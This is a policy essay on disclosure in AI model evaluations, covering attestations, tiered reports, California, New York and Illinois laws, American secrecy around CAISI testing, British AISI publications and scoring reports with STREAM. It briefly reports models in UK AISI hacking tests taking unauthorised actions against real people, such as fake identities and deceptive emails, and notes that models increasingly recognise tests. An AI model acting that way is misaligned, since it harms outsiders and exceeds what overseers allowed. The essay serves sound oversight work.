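An attestation is a signed statement in which an independent party confirms that it has seen the withheld details and reports what it found. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer omit sensitive details from the public report, show them to a third party such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. They flag the criteria for which attestations are most likely to be necessary. Developers may also use them for other criteria if they reasonably believe that publishing the details would be against the public interest.

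An attestation can cover things that no sample or statistic could show, such as whether the questions on growing viruses are realistic. The third party does not need its own copy of the withheld material. Charnock and colleagues describe how other industries use confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. Cryptography may eventually replace some attestations. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets someone prove a statement about data without revealing it. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

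### Three audiences

Tiered disclosure means giving different amounts of detail to different readers. ISED's guidance has three tiers:

| Audience | What it should get |
| --- | --- |
| The public | Enough to understand the result, with as little as possible that could help an attacker |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments, evaluation networks and independent overseers | More sensitive information, under suitable controls |
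| The developer or owner of the system | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities it needs to fix |

Readers in one of these tiers should not automatically see everything shown to the tier below. The developer needs to know how testers defeated its safeguards, but an outside evaluator should not give the developer its private test questions, because the developer could train on them. Withholding the questions is difficult if the model runs on the developer's own servers, since they pass through those servers during the test. The evaluator then needs a promise that the developer won't store the questions or train on them, and the report should disclose whether the evaluator got one.

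American intelligence agencies have a more developed version of the public tier, called a tearline. This is a portion of a report that gives its substance to a wider group of readers without identifying sensitive sources or methods. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (Directive 209) has governed tearlines since 2012 and lists eight categories of information that a writer may leave out. These include details that identify a source and information that a foreign government supplied on restrictive terms, but not information that is merely embarrassing.

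Several of the directive's rules would suit AI evaluations:

- The facts and judgments in a tearline must be consistent with the full report.
- An agency that refuses a request for a tearline must justify the refusal, and the requester can appeal to the agency's head.
- The agency must normally answer a request within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.
- If the agency later changes its assessment of a source's credibility, it must inform the tearline's readers.

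ISED's guidance has nothing as specific. The rule on consistency is probably the most valuable, because a public version can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. If the restricted version expresses low confidence that the model is safe, the public version must too. A trusted body that has read both can confirm this in one line of its attestation.

The directive also requires tearlines about unevaluated threats inside the United States to state how credible the source is. Writers must use "undetermined" if they know too little to judge and "potentially credible" if they have some basis for believing the source. These labels are crude, but a reader of the 2002 estimate would have learned more from "undetermined" than from "credible defector". An older directive, ODNI's *ICD 208*, encourages agencies to say in a less secret version of a report that a fuller one exists. A public model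 report should do the same and name the bodies that have the restricted version.

The comparison with tearlines is limited because they mostly go to officials and emergency services, who have the right to ask for more information and to appeal. Readers of a model report have neither right unless a law gives it to them.

### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. The main duties apply to large developers, defined as those that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

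California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and they may appear in a model card. The developer may make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

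This rule is sensible but has a large gap. It applies to text that a developer removes from a document, but the law requires only summaries, so a developer can leave an awkward detail out of its summary without having to justify the omission. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may cover the worst omissions, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

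California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, normally every three months. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers removed assessments of these risks from the public disclosure requirements during drafting and made the summaries confidential. The law also exempts the summaries from public records requests, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

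The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's redaction rule almost word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version would have let the state's attorney general read an unredacted copy of a developer's safety protocol. The final version gives oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and its redaction clause requires only that the developer keep the unredacted text. The attorney general could presumably demand that text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

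Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit of whether a large developer complies with the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor must get unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, though the developer may ban copying and require the auditor to read them on site. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report.

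The Illinois authorities also receive the redacted copy. The law lets the developer choose what to redact, within grounds like California's (DLA Piper, 2026), so an auditor paid by the developer may see more than the attorney general. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests, which suggests that the authorities might receive one. It also requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, as California does.

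Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the EU's AI Office their full model report by the time they release the model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish a summary only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

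| | California and New York | Illinois | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same, plus a redacted audit report | A summary of the model report, where necessary |
| Authorities | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus the redacted audit report | The full model report |
| Grounds for redaction in public | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Much the same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
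| Duty to justify each redaction | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, in the Senate's text | None stated |
| Status | California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. | Signed in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start in 2028. | Published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. |

The European arrangement lets an official with some power to act read the evidence. The American laws give the public firmer rights to a summary and an explanation of what is missing. A legislator could provide both. It would also help to require developers to publish a salted hash of the full text beside each redacted document, so that an inspector could confirm years later that the developer had kept the original unaltered.

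### Two versions of the laboratory test entry

For the laboratory test, the evaluator writes a public version of the report and a restricted version for a government AI institute. The table gives only the items that differ between the two versions or that explain an omission. All the details are invented.

| Item | Public version | Restricted version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 100 questions on 25 procedures in cell culture, genetics and microbiology. We withhold all of them to prevent contamination. Twelve of them, on three procedures, could also help someone grow a dangerous virus. | All 100 questions, the marking guide and the names of the procedures. |
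| Examples | One synthetic question and answer. The model scored 84% on 50 such questions, so they are about as hard as the real ones. | The model's answers to all 100 real questions, with the grader's marks. |
| Results by procedure | All four right on 16 procedures, three on 3, two on 4 and one on 2. | The score on each procedure, including 11 out of 12 on the three most sensitive ones. |
| Redaction for the developer | We removed one sentence about the model's design, which the developer considers a trade secret. It does not affect the score or our judgments. | The full sentence. |
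| Hash commitment | One hash, which the institute published a week before the test. It covers the questions, the marking guide and the threshold of 60. We made no other commitments. | The file and the salt. |
| Judgments | Our two judgments, with their likelihoods and our confidence in them. | The same, word for word. |
| Later release | We will publish the 88 less sensitive questions when we retire the test. | The institute will keep the other 12 confidential. |

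The developer gets a third document. It describes the kinds of dangerous answers the model gave, so that the developer can improve its safeguards, but it omits the questions.

The institute's attestation might read:

> We chose 20 of the 100 questions at random, and two of our biologists spent two days checking them against the marking guide and the model's answers. They found 19 sound and one ambiguous. We also read all 12 sensitive questions and agree that publishing them would be dangerous. The file matches the hash we published before the test, and the public version is consistent with the restricted one. We did not rerun the model or check the human experts' scores. The evaluator did not pay us and could not change this statement.

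Readers can use this attestation to estimate how much ambiguous questions could have affected the score. One ambiguous question in a random 20 suggests about five in the whole test, though there could be 20 or so. Even if all 20 had wrongly counted in the model's favour, the score would still be above the threshold of 60. Readers could not have worked this out if the institute had said only that it "reviewed the test and found it satisfactory".

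### Whether an attestation earns trust

Critics can object that an attestation requires readers who doubted the evaluator to trust the institute instead, still without seeing the questions. Like METR, the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

How much a signature should reassure readers depends on how often the institute would sign a faulty test. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that the hidden questions have a serious fault, and the institute signs 95% of sound tests. If it also signs half of the faulty ones, its signature lowers the chance of a serious fault only to 12%. If it signs a tenth of the faulty ones, the chance falls to 3%. If it signs faulty tests as often as sound ones, the chance stays at 20%.

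The objection is therefore right about an institute that has never refused to sign a statement, and readers can't assess an institute that keeps its refusals private. Attesting bodies should publish how many statements they have refused or qualified. Developers should also name every body they approached. Otherwise, a developer could ask four institutes and publish only the statement from the one that was satisfied.

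An attesting body can build a track record, which evaluators mostly lack. When the evaluator retires the laboratory test and publishes 88 of the questions, other biologists can check whether the institute's verdict on them was fair. The 12 most sensitive questions may never be published, so a second attestation from an unconnected institute would be worth getting for those.

### Harmless details that combine

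Another objection is that tiered disclosure can fail because an attacker can combine published details that are each harmless alone. Suppose the public report gives a score of 83 out of 100. A year later, the evaluator drops one procedure that biosecurity experts consider too dangerous and republishes the old result as 79 out of 96. Anyone can subtract to find that the model got all four questions on the dangerous procedure right. If a question-writer has listed the other 24 procedures in a conference talk, an expert may be able to name the missing one.

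ISED advises evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from the information they share about adversarial testing. Doing this properly requires a list of everything already public about the test, including talks, earlier reports and anything the developer has released. The evaluator can then ask a biologist who hasn't seen the restricted version to work out as much of it as possible from that list. If the biologist succeeds, the evaluator can publish broader categories or leave the old score unchanged.

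The objection is a good reason for care, but taken to its limit it would justify publishing nothing, since nobody can foresee every combination. An evaluator who withholds information on these grounds should be able to describe the dangerous combination to a trusted body.

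## When governments keep evaluation results secret

A government institute is the obvious choice to review what a public report leaves out. But in 2026, the American government began keeping more of its evaluation results and rules secret, leaving the public fewer ways to check the models or the officials who test them.

### The June order and the halt

CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department, has done most of the American government's testing of AI models. In late 2024, under an earlier name, it worked with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude before release. UK AISI lists posts on both tests. According to NIST, its parent agency, CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

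That spring, the White House began to intervene. In April, it forced out the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. In May, it had the centre take down an announcement of plans to work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The three agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The passage quoted in Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* instructs the agencies to "develop and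 maintain a classified benchmarking process", although some later coverage treated the secrecy as optional. The process covers only hacking, not biology or chemistry.

Under the order, a developer may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the access terms include nondisclosure requirements.

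About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented the order. The story, which Hindustan Times carried under the title *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources, and the White House statement it quotes neither confirms nor denies the halt. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing, so the halt may have been as much about who controls testing as about any danger in the reports.

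The halt was also incomplete. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Six days later, CAISI and the British institute published an assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. That was still the newest model assessment in a partial list of NIST news in mid-November.

On 4 August, the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on its draft framework for reviewing models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the document. Some of it leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but someone familiar with the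 briefing said that neither term had a clear definition. Open-weight models appear to be exempt. If so, the government is keeping secret how it reviews the American models covered by the framework, even though it has published results for Chinese models that are exempt.

The centre took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that another executive order had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

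On 8 November, AP reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. AP's claim about research is too broad, because the centre issued guidance on AI incidents in October and sought comments on another draft in November, but it seems right for assessments of models. The centre's mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, still includes leading "unclassified evaluations", but unclassified results do not have to be published.

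### What a CAISI report contained

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages and shows what readers stand to lose. It gives scores on nine capability benchmarks for the Chinese model and for named American ones. Three of the rows, with standard errors, are:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known flaws) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
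| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |

Mythos Preview is far ahead on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 does at least as well on the puzzles. Someone told only that the government had found Mythos better at hacking would not learn this.

In the report, CAISI also checks the developer's claims. Z.ai, which made GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI had written and kept private, so contamination could not have raised the model's score.

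Much of the rest is the kind of detail that STREAM calls for. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the capability tests. It disclosed that Z.ai's recommended prompt raised the mathematics scores by 5–10% and that its own scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

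CAISI described secret tests without giving them away. One test consists of 30 requests for help with hacking, and the report lists the activities they cover but none of the requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of them but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack without an openly malicious purpose. The report's two-sentence description of the biology test is too short. It omits the number of questions, which would not help anyone make a weapon.

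Publication also lets readers catch inconsistencies and ask about them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while the earlier report gave it 21.4%. The gap is almost three times the standard error in the earlier report, and the later report doesn't explain it. It may only reflect a different setup.

The Kimi K3 report is less informative about American models. On a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which the text doesn't name, reached 28.5.

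Government reports on American models were already infrequent before the halt. The stand-alone ones in the two institutes' lists date from 2024, and since then American scores have mostly served as comparisons in reports on Chinese models. But the halt came just as the government started to act on its tests. In June, it imposed export controls that effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market for a time. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and that its results had little influence on the decision. A published assessment would have let outsiders judge whether the evidence justified the controls.

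### How much Britain publishes

The British institute is more open, though less open than its reputation suggests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on tests of more than 30 systems over two years. The report combines the results to show trends and is explicitly not meant to compare specific models or developers. It also withholds the details of high-risk tasks.

The document is still useful. It reports that the institute's private biology and chemistry tests have more than 280 open-ended questions each, and that experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote plans for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). A minister can learn that AI in general has become more dangerous,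 but not whether a particular model is safe to release.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the reasons for publishing as strengthening transparency, building trust and providing evidence for public debate. These reasons also apply to naming models. The institute presumably avoids naming them partly because it depends on developers for access, which is voluntary in Britain too.

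The British institute sometimes names the models it tests. In summer 2026, it disclosed that models in its own hacking tests had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The disclosure embarrassed the institute as well as the developers, because its staff had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. The institute's findings also reach the public through developers' own documents. According to Transformer, those for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the institute and none found by CAISI.

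| Document | Names the models? | Gives scores? | Main omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Yes, including American ones | Yes, with errors | Questions in the private tests |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | The Chinese ones; the text leaves leading American ones unnamed | Yes, with errors in the charts | Which American models scored what on the network attack |
| UK AISI's trends report | Mostly not | Mostly combined | Results by model, and details of dangerous tasks |
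| White House framework | Unknown | Unknown | The whole document |

American policy may limit what Britain can publish. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro when it published its article.

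The report fits with Anthropic's refusal to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, since Anthropic said at the time that nobody outside the United States had access. But the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy was either new or about who tests first. The order still matters, because if American testers use most of the time before a launch and publish nothing, and British testers start only after the launch, the public will have no government result when the model comes out.

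### The case for secrecy

The White House has not publicly explained why it is withholding the framework. Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid outside input. The best case for secrecy therefore has to be inferred.

Part of the case for secrecy is easy to accept. A realistic hacking test may use flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing the test would hand those flaws to attackers. Publication could also contaminate the test. Detailed results show which kinds of attack a model does best, which would help a criminal choose a tool or a foreign government decide which model's weights to steal.

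The government may also want the results for itself. The news site Semafor suggests that the real use of the reviews is to give officials early knowledge of new capabilities, which could help with offensive hacking as well as defence. A country that is first to learn that a model can break into a certain kind of system gains by keeping it secret. On this view, the reviews are closer to intelligence gathering than to product testing, and intelligence agencies aren't expected to publish what they learn.

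Keeping thresholds secret is harder to justify. It hides the framework from almost everyone except the developers, who were in the room on 4 August and have the most reason to game it. A developer that knows the threshold could, in theory, make a model score just below it. The classified benchmarks may contain details that even developers don't get. Since the process is voluntary, a developer that wants to avoid it can choose not to submit its model.

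### Critics who want opposite things

Groups that rarely agree have objected to this secrecy. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) accepts in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that officials should withhold anything that could help with an attack. But he thinks narrow restrictions could do that, and sees no justification for hiding the criteria or the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art".

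Londoño sees the purpose of an evaluation as giving people a second opinion on the developer's claims. An evaluation can't do this if nobody knows who the evaluators are or what they checked, because people then have to trust two parties instead of one. Secrecy also invites suspicion, since people may attribute an approval to political favour and a refusal, such as the export controls on Anthropic, to a grudge.

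Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which worries more about powerful companies than about heavy regulation, objects that the public can't scrutinise the quality or relevance of the benchmarks or see which organisations are shaping the framework. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, another free-market group, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". In the same article, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, argues that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work.

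These critics would disagree about the framework once it was published. Thierer expects it to be too burdensome, and Ibrahim is concerned that harmful abilities could go unnoticed. At most one of them can be right about any given rule, and nobody outside the process can tell which. Their agreement that the framework should be public is more persuasive because they expect to find different faults in it.

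### Perhaps there is little to hide

Semafor concludes that the government isn't withholding information, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". Some evidence supports this. If the person who described the August briefing is right, the framework's central terms were still undefined three days after its deadline. Public hacking tests were also becoming too easy for AI. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, whose AI agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He thinks the field is "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

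The NSA may have much better tests than the public ones, and outsiders have no way to know. CAISI had methods, including private benchmarks, and had published descriptions of them. If the framework really is thin, that explains the secrecy better than it justifies it, because publishing the framework would give attackers nothing and outside researchers could help improve it.

Developers mainly want to know what to expect. Axios reports that leading laboratories have objected to the government's largely improvised testing, and OpenAI has called for CAISI to get more money and responsibility. A private framework can satisfy the companies that have seen it, but smaller developers can't plan around rules they haven't read. Nolan reports that even companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent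 government approval. The wish for predictable rules is therefore a strong argument for publication when it comes from small companies, but a weaker one than it first appears when it comes from large ones.

### The facts that would settle it

The two sides disagree partly about what the tests are for. Secrecy does little harm if the tests are meant to warn officials early, but a secret test can't reassure the public. The administration seems to want the tests to serve both purposes, since it cites national security but also lets companies benefit from having passed a review. It could keep the early warnings secret, but then it shouldn't present a review as evidence that a model is safe.

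The rest of the dispute is about facts, including whether publishing thresholds has helped anyone evade them. The coverage of the August decision includes no such case in AI, although OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own thresholds for years. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons, apparently making it harder to cross, but outsiders could object because both versions were public.

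Volkswagen's diesel fraud supports keeping the exact test private and publishing the threshold. The emissions limits and the laboratory procedure were both public, and the company wrote software that recognised the procedure and cut emissions only during the test. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the procedure. But researchers in West Virginia helped to expose the fraud by driving the cars on ordinary roads and comparing their emissions with the public limits. They could not have made that comparison if the limits had been secret. The case applies well to AI because models increasingly recognise tests too.

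Governments should also disclose whether any outsider has checked their secret tests. No public account of the American process mentions such a check. This should worry officials as well as critics, because serious errors in private tests can go unnoticed for a long time. Errors were found in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, most of which are private. A classified test with that many errors could lead officials to clear a dangerous model or block a harmless one, and the few people allowed to see the test might never notice the errors.

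Officials could fix this without publishing any test questions. They could give a few outside specialists clearance to inspect the tests and publish their attestation, and do the same for congressional staff. They could also say how many models they have reviewed, which agencies took part and how many reviews led to changes. An attacker would learn nothing useful from this unless the numbers were very small.

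### A public notice for a classified result

Suppose that a government institute had run the laboratory test on an unreleased model and classified the result. It could still publish something like this:

> We have tested an unreleased American model on 100 private questions about laboratory troubleshooting. We cannot rule out that it has an expert's ability. We have classified the questions because some could help an attacker, and the score because the model is not yet public. Three biologists from outside the government read every question and judged 95 of them sound. We gave the developer our findings 12 days before the planned release. When the developer releases the model, we will name it and publish the score, or explain why we still cannot.

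The notice gives critics the outside check and a date for further disclosure. An attacker learns only that some unnamed model may be good at biology, which is already known.

Publishing the score of 83, as promised in the last sentence, would reveal little to an attacker once the model is on sale, because anyone can then ask the model about a failed experiment. Officials might object that the score could draw attention to the model, but it would tell a hospital or university a good deal when deciding whether to give its staff access. The institute could reasonably keep the results for each procedure classified for as long as the model is in use.

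## Checking a finished report

Most people who rely on an evaluation see only the public report, and a system card can run to more than 200 pages. A reviewer, journalist or regulator who reads from the first page may run out of time before reaching the parts that matter. Starting from the developer's decisions and working backwards is quicker.

### An order of work

1. Find the claims behind the decisions to release the model and to choose its safeguards, and copy out their exact wording.
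2. Trace each claim to the tests that support it, and each test to a specific number.
3. List the details a reader would need about those tests but can't find.
4. Ask whether the conclusion would follow if every statement in the report were true.

There are usually only a few such claims. For Mythos 5.1, the main ones in biology and chemistry were that the model might cross the CB-1 threshold and that it did not cross CB-2. The reviewer should copy the wording from both the summary and the main text, because the two can differ even in careful work. For example, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of public test results. Its abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, but its main text gives 101,955 and 12.

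The database is a good example of how to make scores traceable. For each score, it records the benchmark family, any collection the benchmark belongs to, the benchmark itself, the part the model took, and the scoring rule. For example, it traces GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH to accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark. If a reviewer can't find these details for a score in a model report, the report is incomplete.

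Which missing details matter most depends on the conclusion:

| Conclusion | Look first for |
| --- | --- |
| The model lacks the ability | Active safeguards, refusals, effort on prompts and tools, days of testing, and the score that would have changed the conclusion |
| The model has the ability | Contamination, cheating, a lenient grader, and the conditions in which human experts worked |

### How to score a report with STREAM

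STREAM gives reviewers a list of details to look for and scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. A report that includes every item in the minimum for a criterion gets 0.5 points. If it lacks any of them, it gets 0, even if it includes some of the harder details. To get the full point, it must meet the minimum and include most of the remaining items.

Some of the 28 criteria apply only to certain tests. Three apply only if the test uses human graders, three only if it uses a model grader, three only if there is a human baseline, and two only if there isn't one.

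| Grading | With a human baseline | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People or a model | 23 | 22 |
| Multiple choice, no grader | 20 | 19 |

The laboratory test has 23, because the five criteria on human graders and missing baselines drop out.

### A flawed entry that scores 15 out of 23

Suppose a developer runs the laboratory test on another model and publishes this entry, with the grader's real name filled in:

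> This test measures whether the model can give expert-level advice to a novice whose biology experiments have failed. Such advice could help the novice make a known virus. Biologists tell us such failures are a common obstacle. We set a rule-out threshold of 60 in advance, just below the experts' average. Two molecular biologists on our staff wrote the 100 written questions and the marking guide, and two others checked them. An unmodified commercial model marked each answer once, as right or wrong, against the guide. It agreed with two molecular biologists on 45 of 50 answers (Cohen's kappa 0.80). We tested the released model with a prompt to reason step by step, one attempt per question, and no tools or extra software. It scored 55 in one run (95% interval 42 to 68). We did not test other conditions. Twelve molecular biologists with doctorates, recruited through two universities, averaged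 65 (95% interval 59 to 71). They had up to ten hours and could search the web. We conclude that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability, and we have released it with our standard safeguards. A score of 60 or more would have changed this conclusion.

This is better than most real entries, and a reviewer might score it like this:

| Group | Points | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 2 of 3 | A sample question |
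| Construction and grading | 5.5 of 6 | The grader's prompt |
| Elicitation | 1.5 of 3 | Anything about safeguards during the test; the prompt's wording, token limit and temperature |
| Performance | 2.5 of 3 | Whether anyone checked for contamination |
| Baselines | 2.5 of 3 | The experts' pay and the time they spent |
| Interpretation | 1 of 5 | A forecast, the time allowed for review, any disagreements, the weight of other evidence, and whether the developer registered its conditions |
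| Total | 15 of 23 | |

Another reviewer's score might differ by a point or so. For instance, a strict reviewer could take off half a point because the entry doesn't mention that written answers are easier than laboratory work.

The elicitation row omits whether the safeguards were on, which could invalidate the report's conclusion. Suppose they were on, and the model refused 30 of the 100 questions and answered 55 of the other 70 correctly, or 79%. If it would do equally well on the 30 it refused, its score without safeguards would be about 79%, well above both the threshold and the experts' average. The developer would have ruled out an ability that the model probably has.

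A report loses one point for leaving out the safeguards, the same as for leaving out how long the safety team had to consider the results. If the developer had listed the safeguards, disclosed the 30 refusals and explained why it didn't try to get past them, the total would have risen to 16 and the conclusion would no longer have held.

Two other faults do not lower the score, because STREAM does not grade reasoning. The interval extends above the threshold, and the threshold is too close to the experts' average. A reviewer can find both from the numbers in the entry.

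The safest approach is to decide, before scoring, which criteria the conclusion depends on, and to reject the conclusion if the report scores zero on any of them. A total score, such as 15 out of 23, is at most a rough summary.

### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These three reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so a typical report was probably worse.

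Two reviewers scored most of the tests separately, though only one initially scored the Gemini report. The three authors then met to settle disagreements and invited the companies' safety teams to object. All three had helped write STREAM, so they were not neutral about whether its criteria were right.

Coverage was patchy within each report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for its ProtocolQA test but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. By the same count, the flawed entry above would meet 18 of 23, more than any test in Anthropic's report. Readers should also check the denominators. The 20 for ProtocolQA is the usual number for a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, but OpenAI had made the questions open-ended.

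The companies could learn a lot from one another. Across all the tests, 16 of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one entry, and eight were fully met by at least one. All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only the other two gave human scores.

No report met the other seven criteria. In particular, none included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic's report cited a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge, but without an example, readers could not tell whether the questions required recall of facts or planning. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have worried about security or contamination if they published sample questions, but argue that a developer can black out a pathogen's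 name and that publishing one question carries little risk of contamination.

The reports came out before STREAM did, so the audit shows what companies disclosed without it. No STREAM audit of a model released in 2026 appears to be public. Newer assessments, such as the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, grade whole developers rather than individual tests. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but nobody seems to have measured whether the same gaps remain.

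### A hundred thousand public scores

Ghosh and colleagues took a much broader and shallower approach. Their database covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations. Software collects the results from leaderboards, testing frameworks and direct contributions, then checks which details are present. The list of details comes from a review of 52 papers on evaluation.

The main gap was in the settings needed to rerun a test. Of about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6%, and temperature, which controls randomness, was missing from 93.9%. For agent tasks, every result lacked a description of the test's plan and limits.

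Developers seemed to disclose less than outsiders. The database had scores from both the developer and someone else for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. The gap may reflect tools more than candour, since testing frameworks can record settings automatically, whereas a developer may put them in a PDF that the software never reads.

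The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the 28 documentation details that the team looked for. But many of those details come from separate descriptions of the benchmarks, and the database had matched descriptions to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so part of the gap comes from the database. Ghosh and colleagues' attribution of the patterns to the public record itself therefore seems too strong for this figure.

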